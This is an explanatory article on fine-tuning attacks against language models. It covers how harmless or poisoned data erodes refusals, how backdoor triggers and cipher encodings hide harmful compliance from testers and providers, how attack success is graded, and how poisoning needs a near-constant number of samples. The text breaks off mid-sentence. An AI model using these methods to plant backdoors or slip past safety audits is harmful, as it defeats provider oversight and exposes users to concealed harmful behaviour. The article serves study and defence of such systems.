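# Fine-tuning attacks on GPT models that use ciphers and backdoor triggers

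## How fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals

Companies such as OpenAI put their models through safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests, before releasing them. Customers can then adapt a model to a particular job, such as sorting support tickets, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, usually of prompts paired with answers. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. In a fine-tuning attack, an attacker chooses the training examples in order to change the model's behaviour. The attacker can also remove refusals selectively, so that the model still refuses harmful requests written in the ordinary way but complies when they carry a secret signal or are written in an encoding it learned during fine-tuning. Researchers have built such models from several generations of OpenAI's GPT series, from GPT-3.5 Turbo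 to GPT-4.1, and from openly available models.

### Refusal as a learned tendency

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. This pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, some of it dangerous, and no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers train that habit into the model later. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name the two usual methods: instruction tuning, which trains the model on written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes an answer more likely if people prefer it to the alternatives. The safety dataset in *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending fine-tuning services, consists simply of harmful prompts,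 each paired with a refusal.

Safety training of this kind leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Developers can try to keep some of it out from the start. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, describes filtering hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data of two open models before teaching them to refuse. Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal much more likely than the opening words of an answer after certain requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a routing problem. In this account, general knowledge and representations of harmful content share the same parameters, and safety training mainly directs the harmful content towards a refusal at the output. Further training adjusts those parameters, so it can change where the harmful content is directed.

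### What fine-tuning optimises

A fine-tuning API is a service through which customers fine-tune a provider's model without holding its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The customer uploads a file of example conversations. Each one has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user message $u_i$ and the answer the customer wants, $a_i$. Qi and colleagues write the training on $m$ such examples as

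$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the safety-trained model and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The model writes one token at a time, so each term breaks up into a sum over the tokens of the answer:

$$-\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i) = -\sum_{t} \log p\left(a_{i,t} \mid s_i, u_i, a_{i,<t}\right)$$

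If the model gives the next token of the customer's answer a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the total loss, which makes the customer's answers more likely.

Suppose a bakery fine-tunes a model on a few hundred questions about cakes and opening hours. Every term in the sum concerns those topics, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a request for help with a crime. It also doesn't penalise the new weights for differing from the old ones. The earlier safety training affects fine-tuning only by setting the starting point $\theta$. If an adjustment makes the cake answers more likely but also makes refusals rarer, the loss still falls and training keeps the adjustment. The bakery could protect the refusals by adding examples of them to its file, because the loss would then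 rise whenever they became less likely, but few customers have a reason to think of doing this.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. Training on overtly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to around 90%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because both models are several generations old, but the study prompted much of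 the research that followed.

Newer open models still have this weakness. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two models of seven to eight billion parameters on 100 harmless Alpaca examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a grader judges the model to have answered. The rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1 and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5. For versions that the researchers had first given extra safety training, it rose from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

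General damage to the models may explain some of the lost refusals, but not all of them. The same training cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and a customer would probably notice a decline that large. But Qwen lost most of its refusals and fewer than five points on MMLU. The researchers also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. With LoRA, 100 examples did no harm to refusals in either model, but 5,000 examples took Llama to 44.8% while its MMLU score stayed above 65%. (Qwen held up much better, at 9.1%.) So refusals can erode in a model that otherwise still works. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar result: LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially reduced safety in the same Llama-3.1 model and in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, though less than training on harmful data did.

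Researchers still disagree about why refusals are more fragile than other abilities. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposals from earlier work. Safety training may act mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, or on a small fraction of the parameters, or the model may return to its earlier behavior because pretraining is so much more extensive. Another proposal is that some fine-tuning examples change the weights in ways that conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this last idea by selecting the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least, and the attack success rate was still between 53% and 71%. Conflicting examples can therefore make the loss of refusals worse, but they are not necessary for it.

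The damage also took little data to repair. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. This would be expected if the training had left the model's knowledge of what to refuse intact and weakened only its link to the output. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether any of this applies to the largest current models.

### Tying behaviour to a signal

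Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals for harmful requests in general, so a tester who sends a few hundred harmful prompts in plain English will notice. An attacker who wants the model to pass as safe needs to weaken refusals only on certain prompts, and training with the ordinary fine-tuning loss is enough to do this.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A harmless example is a model that answers in German for a user named Ottilie and in English for everyone else. The training file would pair Ottilie's questions with German answers and other users' questions with English ones. The loss conditions every answer on the whole prompt, including the name, so the model can make both sets of answers likely only by using the name to choose the language. The English examples matter as much as the German ones because,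 without them, nothing in the loss would stop the model from answering other users in German too.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) states this formally. Let $g(x,t)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger $t$ applied to it, and $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants. The training set is then the union of two parts:

$$D = \{(x_i, y_i)\} \cup \{(g(x_j, t),\ y_j^*)\}$$

Training on $D$ uses the same loss as before. Nothing about the procedure is unusual except the data.

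Researchers often experiment with language switching because it is harmless and easy to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained an open model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They also tested strings that resembled the trigger, and these seldom caused the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a short Latin phrase. In an attack on safety training, the model instead refuses harmful requests without the trigger and complies with them when the trigger is present. Qi and colleagues had already tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

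In a cipher attack, the model learns to exchange harmful content in encoded text. A simple encoding replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "Where is the library?" becomes "Xifsf jt uif mjcsbsz?" and the answer "On the left" becomes "Po uif mfgu". Some encodings look like scrambled text, while others hide the message inside ordinary-looking English. A model may not be able to converse in an encoding it hasn't practised, so attackers usually train it in two phases. The first teaches the encoding on harmless text, and the second uses encoded examples to train the behaviour the attacker wants. In a harmless version, the model could first practise translating everyday sentences into shifted letters and back, then learn to answer shifted questions in shifted rhyme. It would then rhyme in shifted letters and write prose in plain English. In the attack, the second phase trains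 compliance with harmful requests instead of rhyming. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) summarises this method, which Halawi and colleagues introduced in 2024 as "covert malicious fine-tuning".

A backdoor attack normally leaves the request and the answer readable, so a person or filter reading the conversation can recognise a harmful answer. A cipher attack hides both from anyone who does not know the encoding, but the model has to learn the cipher before the attack can work.

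### Who can see what

Most of the research on GPT models assumes that the attacker is a customer. The provider trains the model on its own machines and lets the customer send prompts to it, but never shares the weights. The customer controls the dataset and perhaps a few settings. The defence in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) relies on the provider's access to the dataset and to the model before and after fine-tuning. A provider that hosts the model can also monitor its traffic. The provider doesn't know the customer's intention or the key to the trigger or encoding, although the dataset contains evidence of the key, since the model had to learn it from there. The intention may be innocent even when the data is bad, and *Antibody* counts users who include harmful examples by accident among the cases a provider has to handle.

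This advantage disappears with open weights. Anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and run it unmonitored, and OpenAI concedes that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release. A person who wants harmful answers for private use does not need a trigger or a cipher, because there is no provider to hide from. Conditional behaviour becomes useful again if that person passes the altered model on to others who believe it is safe.

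A third party can also poison data that a developer will train on, which makes the developer the victim. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples and wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. They regard tampering with web text for pretraining as practical, but note that the feasibility of tampering with fine-tuning data, which developers often buy from outside contractors, is less well studied. The developer has every kind of access in this case, but it has no suspicious customer to investigate and may not know which of its many sources to distrust.

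A provider facing a malicious customer can intervene at four points:

1. **Dataset:** before training, it can screen the uploaded examples and reject the job, as Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes for harmful content above a set severity.
2. **Training:** it can change the process itself, for instance by adding refusals to the customer's data.
3. **Finished model:** it can test the tuned model before release, as in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, which lists 13 categories of harm and blocks models that fail too often in any of them.
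4. **Use:** it can monitor prompts, answers or the model's internal activity once the model is in service.

Each of these can hurt legitimate customers by rejecting a sound dataset or blocking a useful model, so *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* treats the provider's task as catching as much harm as possible while keeping the service useful. Conditional attacks are especially hard to detect by testing the finished model, because plain prompts don't reveal behavior that depends on a trigger or encoding. Egler and colleagues found that several attacked models looked relatively safe until the tester used one.

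## How attack success is measured

Nguyen and colleagues' formula for the attack success rate shows how much the figure depends on the researchers' choices. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ harmful requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to it on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the grader, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With one attempt per request ($K = 1$), the rate is the share of requests the model answered harmfully. With more attempts, a request counts as a success if at least one of its $K$ attempts succeeds.

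### The test prompts

Many studies of fine-tuning attacks take their requests from AdvBench, HEx-PHI or StrongREJECT. AdvBench, released in 2023, is the largest, with 520 harmful behaviours written as instructions (*Beware of Your Po!*, 2025). A language model generated them, and the set is repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in it (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024).

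HEx-PHI is a set of 330 requests that Qi and colleagues built for their 2023 experiments, with 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They adapted some requests from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers, took others from AdvBench and generated more with several models. Because the categories follow company rules, they range from malware and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice, and a "harmful" answer in the last two may do little damage. Qi and colleagues left out some prohibited uses, such as legal and medical advice, because OpenAI's models mostly complied with those requests anyway.

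StrongREJECT combines a set of prompts with a grading method. The full set has 313 prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Its makers kept only prompts that major providers' models refused, that had checkable answers, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A high score therefore shows that a model has stopped refusing, but not that it gives hard-to-find help. Some fine-tuning studies use a shorter version of 60 prompts, the same size as the subset the makers gave to human labellers.

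### Three kinds of grader

The simplest grading method is refusal matching. A program searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Qi and colleagues tried a list of 49 phrases and found that it miscounted both harmless and harmful answers. In one case, the model was asked for a misleading gambling post and gave advice on gambling responsibly instead. The answer contained none of the phrases, so it counted as a success. In another, the model gave full instructions for attacking a website and added that such attacks were illegal. The word "illegal" was on the list, so the answer counted as a refusal.

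A second language model can judge the answer instead. Qi and colleagues also gave their GPT-4 judge the provider's usage policy, and counted an answer as harmful only if it got the top score of 5, which meant it did everything the user asked. After Alpaca training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 31.8% by this measure and 44.5% by refusal matching. After training on overtly harmful examples, the judge gave the higher rate, 88.8% compared with 77.0%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3% of those answers, because it mainly detects toxic or explicit language, which instructions for a crime may not contain.

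StrongREJECT also uses a model as judge, but asks it for three separate ratings: whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), how specific it is ($s$, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is ($c$, from 1 to 5). The last two are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged, which gives

$$\text{score} = (1 - r) \times \frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Suppose a user asks how to mend a bicycle puncture, and the model replies that it is happy to help, that punctures are very common and that the right method will fix them. The model has not refused ($r = 0$), but its reply is neither specific ($s = 1$) nor convincing ($c = 1$). The score is $(1 + 1 - 2)/8 = 0$, the same as for a refusal, while refusal matching would record a success. If the judge set $c$ to 3 because of the reply's confident tone, the score would rise to 0.25, still below the 0.5 threshold that Nguyen and colleagues use to separate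 successes from failures. Without a threshold, an average StrongREJECT score isn't a success rate, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the replies scored 1 and the rest 0, or that every reply scored 0.5.

Versions of this grader differ. *GuidedBench* (2025) describes the two quality ratings as running from 0 to 5. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark of graders, reproduces a judge prompt that treats any answer without specific help as a refusal and tells the judge to give the higher rating when in doubt. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the judge receives only the model's final answer, so harmful content that appears only in the reasoning before it doesn't count.

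### How often judges are wrong

Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic graders with human ratings. Five labellers rated 1,361 answers, most of them to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals without changing the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge by 0.21 and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Refusal matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

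StrongREJECT's average error of 0.08 is low partly because most of the answers were harmless, and harmless answers are easy to grade. On answers that the labellers considered at least partly harmful, its scores were off by 0.20 on average. A successful fine-tuning attack produces mostly answers of this kind, so the error there is probably closer to 0.20 than to 0.08.

Qi and colleagues compared their judge's scores with ratings by four of the paper's authors on 400 answers. Agreement on the five-point scale was 0.54 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, with the cut at 3. Their published harmfulness rates use a stricter cut, so the 0.79 does not directly apply to them. The human raters also disagreed among themselves (0.61 on a similar measure, before they discussed their ratings), which suggests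 that some of the judge's apparent error reflects uncertainty about what counts as harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the grader. They tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with 50 AdvBench prompts and graded the answers in three ways. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% by refusal matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 answers selected for the classifier and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The Qwen3 judge was more lenient than the classifier on a method that wraps the request in science fiction, with success rates of 37.3% and 0% respectively. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to settle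 which was right, and they caution that StrongREJECT's original accuracy figures may not hold with a different judge model.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's error will count as a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Likewise, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers, if its errors are independent. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 a hundred times, refusal matching gave a success rate of 100%, while the Qwen3 judge gave 50%. An informal reading by hand put the rate at about 42%.

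### Why encoded answers must be decoded first

Refusal matching fails if a model answers in cipher. With each letter shifted by one, "I can't help with that" becomes "J dbo'u ifmq xjui uibu", which contains no phrase on the list, so the program would count a plain refusal as a successful attack. A judge model may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a harmful answer as gibberish. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* therefore encodes AdvBench prompts, decodes the model's answers and then grades them with StrongREJECT. Egler and colleagues also decode answers before judging them.

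Decoded responses can still be hard to grade. If a model makes spelling mistakes in the encoding, the decoded text will be garbled, and a judge may rate it as less convincing. The first phase of a cipher attack also often teaches translation, so a model might translate the request instead of answering it, much as the small models did with Zulu and Gaelic. A grader therefore needs to check that the decoded text answers the question.

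Reported success rates also depend on which ciphers are included. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* began with two more secure ciphers, but dropped them because the model could not produce harmful answers in them after training. That makes sense for a benchmark of defences, which needs attacks that work, but it makes success rates on the remaining ciphers weak evidence of how often an attacker who picks a new cipher would fail.

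### With the signal, without it and with a near miss

A single rate can't describe a conditional attack. In their 2025 study of data poisoning, Souly and colleagues (a different team from the one behind StrongREJECT, with the same first author) report three:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model shows the trained behaviour.
- **Clean accuracy:** the share of prompts without the trigger on which it behaves normally.
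- **Near-trigger accuracy:** the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which it behaves normally.

A tester could send the harmless model, trained to answer in German only for a user named Ottilie, 100 questions as Ottilie, 100 as other users and 100 as Ottoline. If the model answers 98 of Ottilie's questions in German, all the other users' in English and only 60 of Ottoline's in English, its three rates are 98%, 100% and 60%. The last rate would show that the model had learned a looser rule than intended, perhaps to use German for any name that looks like Ottilie. A loose trigger is easier to set off by accident, so a defender is more likely to notice the backdoor.

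In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. It reached an attack success rate of 96%, a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%, which means that wrong triggers worked about 7% of the time. Clean accuracy doesn't detect excessive refusal, because a model that refused everything would also score 100%. This model refused 39% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, whereas the original Llama refused 6%. A model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples refused 29%, so most of the increase was not due to the backdoor.

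The equivalent test of a cipher attack would use encoded requests, plain requests and requests in a slightly different encoding. It should also include the model before fine-tuning, so that a change in behaviour can be attributed to the fine-tuning. In one example from Egler and colleagues, the original model replied to an encoded request by asking what the scrambled text meant, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code. Egler and colleagues built auditing agents that can do attack-specific elicitation, their term for testing a model with the encoding or trigger that the training data suggests.

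### What zero harmful answers can show

Suppose a tester sends all 520 AdvBench instructions in plain English and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers might still be above zero. If it is $p$, and the prompts are independent draws from the kind of request that matters, the chance of seeing none in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

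For 520 prompts the bound is about 0.6%. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time. Smaller benchmarks give weaker assurance:

| Test set | Prompts | Upper bound after no harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.6% |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 0.9% |
| StrongREJECT, full | 313 | 1.0% |
| StrongREJECT, short | 60 | 4.9% |

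A model that passes the 60-prompt test could still answer almost one harmful request in twenty. The bound for AdvBench is somewhat too low, because its 520 prompts include near-duplicates and so provide less evidence than 520 independent prompts would. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, that bound rises from 0.57% to 0.72%.

Results from plain prompts don't show how the model responds to a trigger. Sending ten thousand more plain prompts would push the upper bound for plain prompts close to zero, but the rate with the trigger could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

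Small test sets are also imprecise when a model gives some harmful answers. The StrongREJECT paper puts the worst-case margin of error for its 313 prompts at $1.64 \times \sqrt{0.25/313} = 0.046$, with 90% confidence. The same formula gives 0.106 for the short version's 60 prompts, so a gap of 0.1 between two models on that version may be noise.

### Lost capability

An attack that removes refusals can also make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues noticed this in 2024 when they tried to reproduce a published jailbreak of GPT-4 and got mostly vague or incoherent text. To separate the two effects, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, so any drop in its StrongREJECT score had to come from worse answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless MMLU questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to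 reduce answer quality the most.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two attacks. An average StrongREJECT score is the share of requests the model doesn't refuse multiplied by the average quality of its answers. An attack that gets the model to answer 95% of requests with an average quality of 0.4 scores 0.38, while one that gets it to answer only 60% but with an average quality of 0.9 scores 0.54. The first attack looks far more successful when measured by refusal matching, but the second gives an attacker more useful material.

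Those experiments changed only the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and its effect on capability varies. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench, which scores general conversation out of 10. Training on overtly harmful examples lowered its score from 8.00 to 7.46, while training on harmless Alpaca data lowered it to 6.68, so a drop in capability is not by itself evidence of an attack.

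Such drops can be hard to interpret. The backdoored Llama model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of the model fine-tuned without poisoned examples fell further, to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to format, because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models sometimes explained an answer instead of giving its letter. More recent papers often report several kinds of test together. *DataShield* (2026), for example, reports attack success on HEx-PHI alongside results on coding and mathematics tests.

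Measuring a cipher attack's success means testing the model's ability in cipher as well as in plain English, since the attacker will use the model in cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* found that small models reasoned much worse in cipher than in plain text on harder science questions, though the gap narrowed as models grew. StrongREJECT's prompts may not capture some of this loss, because they were chosen to be simple enough for a moderately capable model.

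### Why rates from different papers don't form a ranking

Papers that report "attack success on HEx-PHI" can measure different things. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes the benchmark as 330 prompts in 11 categories, but *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses only five, chosen for being genuinely harmful. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) gives Qi and colleagues' judge instructions to GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. Some researchers also filter their prompts. Souly and colleagues' poisoning study dropped questions that the original model did not refuse, which almost guarantees a low success rate before the attack.

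The number of attempts allowed can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. On one open model, Nguyen and colleagues first found that a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and the science-fiction method 32%. They then allowed each method up to five answers per request, which gave the science-fiction method more tries and the rewriting method fewer separate searches. The rewriting method's rate fell to 16%, and the science-fiction method's rose to 66%.

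Success rates measured at different times are hard to compare. A rate for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is weak evidence about GPT-4.1. A judge that runs on a company's servers can also change, so regrading the same answers may give a different result. The definition of harm changes with company policy too. For example, the StrongREJECT paper mentions that OpenAI had lifted its ban on military uses.

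Attack success rates are much safer to compare within a single study than across studies, provided the prompts, the judge and the number of attempts stay the same. A rise from 2% to 90% when the trigger is added is strong evidence of a backdoor even if the judge is somewhat lenient, because leniency would affect both figures. A similar rise is weaker evidence for a cipher attack, because the judge may score decoded answers differently from answers written in plain English.

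## Experiments with backdoor triggers

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that providers test every fine-tuned model on a broad set of harmful requests and hold back the ones that fail. They built a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo to show how such a test can go wrong. In their training file, harmful requests were followed by harmful answers if they contained a short, meaningless phrase, and by refusals if they didn't. They tested the model on HEx-PHI, where GPT-4 was again the judge and 5 was the worst score.

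| Model | Test prompts | Average score | Share scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Plain | 1.13 | 1.8% |
| Trained on harmful examples only | Plain | 4.82 | 91.8% |
| Backdoored | Plain | 1.21 | 4.2% |
| Backdoored | With trigger | 3.84 | 63.3% |

Out of 330 plain requests, the backdoored model gave about 14 answers with the top score, compared with about 6 for the original model. With the trigger, it gave about 209. A stricter pass mark would not have solved the problem, because fine-tuning the original model on harmless Alpaca data had produced a rate of 31.8% on plain requests. A test strict enough to fail the backdoored model would therefore also have failed an honest customer's model, by a much wider margin.

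The refusals in the training file kept prompts without the trigger from exposing the backdoor, but they also reduced compliance. The backdoored model complied 63.3% of the time with the trigger, compared with 91.8% for the openly harmful model without one. This trade-off may not hold generally. Murphy and colleagues reported in July 2025 that triggers can make harmful answers more severe as well as hide them, though their results on small open models were inconsistent.

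These rates are weak evidence about current models. The implication for audits remains more relevant because it depends on what the test leaves out, not on the model.

### Number or proportion

Qi and colleagues built their backdoor with a single dataset, so their experiment could not show how much clean data it would take to stop a backdoor from working. Suppose a backdoor works only if at least 1% of the training examples are poisoned. An attacker would need 10 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 but 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000, so developers could protect themselves by training on more data. If a backdoor instead needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset doesn't protect developers and gives the attacker more places to insert them.

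Earlier studies often reported only the proportion of training data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned documents. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, set out to separate the effects of the two. They began with pretraining, using a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

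The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The datasets mixed ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and triggered harmful requests with harmful answers, in random order. The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples and, separately, the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They ran each combination five times and highlighted the median. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data had very little effect on it. The models continued to refuse harmful requests without the trigger, and near-trigger accuracy also stayed high.

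Repeating the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning API again showed that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more of them than Llama. The reason is unknown because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models, but it could be the training method, the size of each training step or the size of the model.

### Counting German answers

Souly and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a harmless backdoor that makes it answer in German. They started with 125,000 English questions and answers. To poison an example, they added the trigger to the question and replaced the answer with a German translation. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the translations so that the German would match its own style. After training, they asked new questions with the trigger and counted how many the model answered in German. This measure avoids most of the disagreements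 between graders that harmful answers cause.

The researchers built datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. Reporting only proportions would make the backdoor look about a hundred times easier to install in the largest dataset than in the smallest, even though the attacker needed about the same number of poisoned examples.

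The team summarised these runs with a fitted formula for the success rate, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{ASR}(k, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and the rate is close to zero. Each further example shrinks the exponent, which pushes the rate towards 1. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(n/2)}\right)}{\ln 0.9}$$

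The dataset's size appears in the formula only inside a logarithm of a logarithm, so it has very little effect on $k$. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises $k$ by about 17%, a figure that doesn't depend on the constant 0.9. The formula is less reliable for absolute numbers. With its published, rounded constants, it gives 32 and 37 examples for these two dataset sizes, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues also caution that many other formulas would fit the same data.

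The required number of poisoned examples also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 20 and 90 poisoned ones to pass 80%, depending on the learning rate. The experiments show that the required number hardly grows with the dataset when everything else stays the same, but they don't establish a number of poisoned examples that would be safe to ignore.

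Clean data probably does little to weaken a backdoor because clean examples don't contain the trigger. The ordinary fine-tuning loss on those examples therefore has little effect on what the model does when the trigger is present.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of backdoor. They trained a four-billion-parameter model that operates software tools to take a hidden extra action when a trigger is present. Across 161 training runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, the number of poisoned examples again predicted success, while their proportion did not. Near the threshold, success also depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same mixture, differing only in their random starting point, had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final losses were almost identical, and a developer watching the loss during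 training would have seen nothing unusual in any of them.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data keeps the backdoor tied to its trigger. Among the successful runs, 31 of the 36 models trained with relatively plentiful clean data took the hidden action on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 7 of the 27 trained with relatively little.

### When clean data creates the backdoor

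In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that had no effect until they added clean data to it. Their main example also involves German, but the training data contains no German words.

Clarke and colleagues told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that were plain lists of numbers. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from data like this if another copy of the same model wrote it, which is called subliminal learning. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 lists and asked it everyday questions, such as a request for a short story. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

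Next, they mixed in clean lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for nobody in particular. The more clean lists they added, the more often the model answered in German. With 100,000 of them, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt mentioned another name or no name.

Several checks ruled out simpler explanations. The larger dataset meant more training steps, so the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as long, and the model still didn't use German. When they made the poisoned set twenty times larger, without clean data, the model used German at most 4.0% of the time. Removing the names from all the prompts reduced the rate to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. When they kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the proportions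 of clean and poisoned lists, the rate was 0% for either kind alone and peaked at 58.7% for a mixture.

Every poisoned example contained both the name Michael and the task of continuing a list of numbers, so training could link the trait to either one. It apparently linked the trait mostly to the task, which takes up far more of the prompt than the name does. Everyday questions don't involve number lists, so the trait never appeared in response to them. With the clean examples, which contained the same task without the trait, the name was the only good predictor.

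Clarke and colleagues put this argument into a simple regression model. The strength of the trait on triggered prompts, from 0 to 1, is

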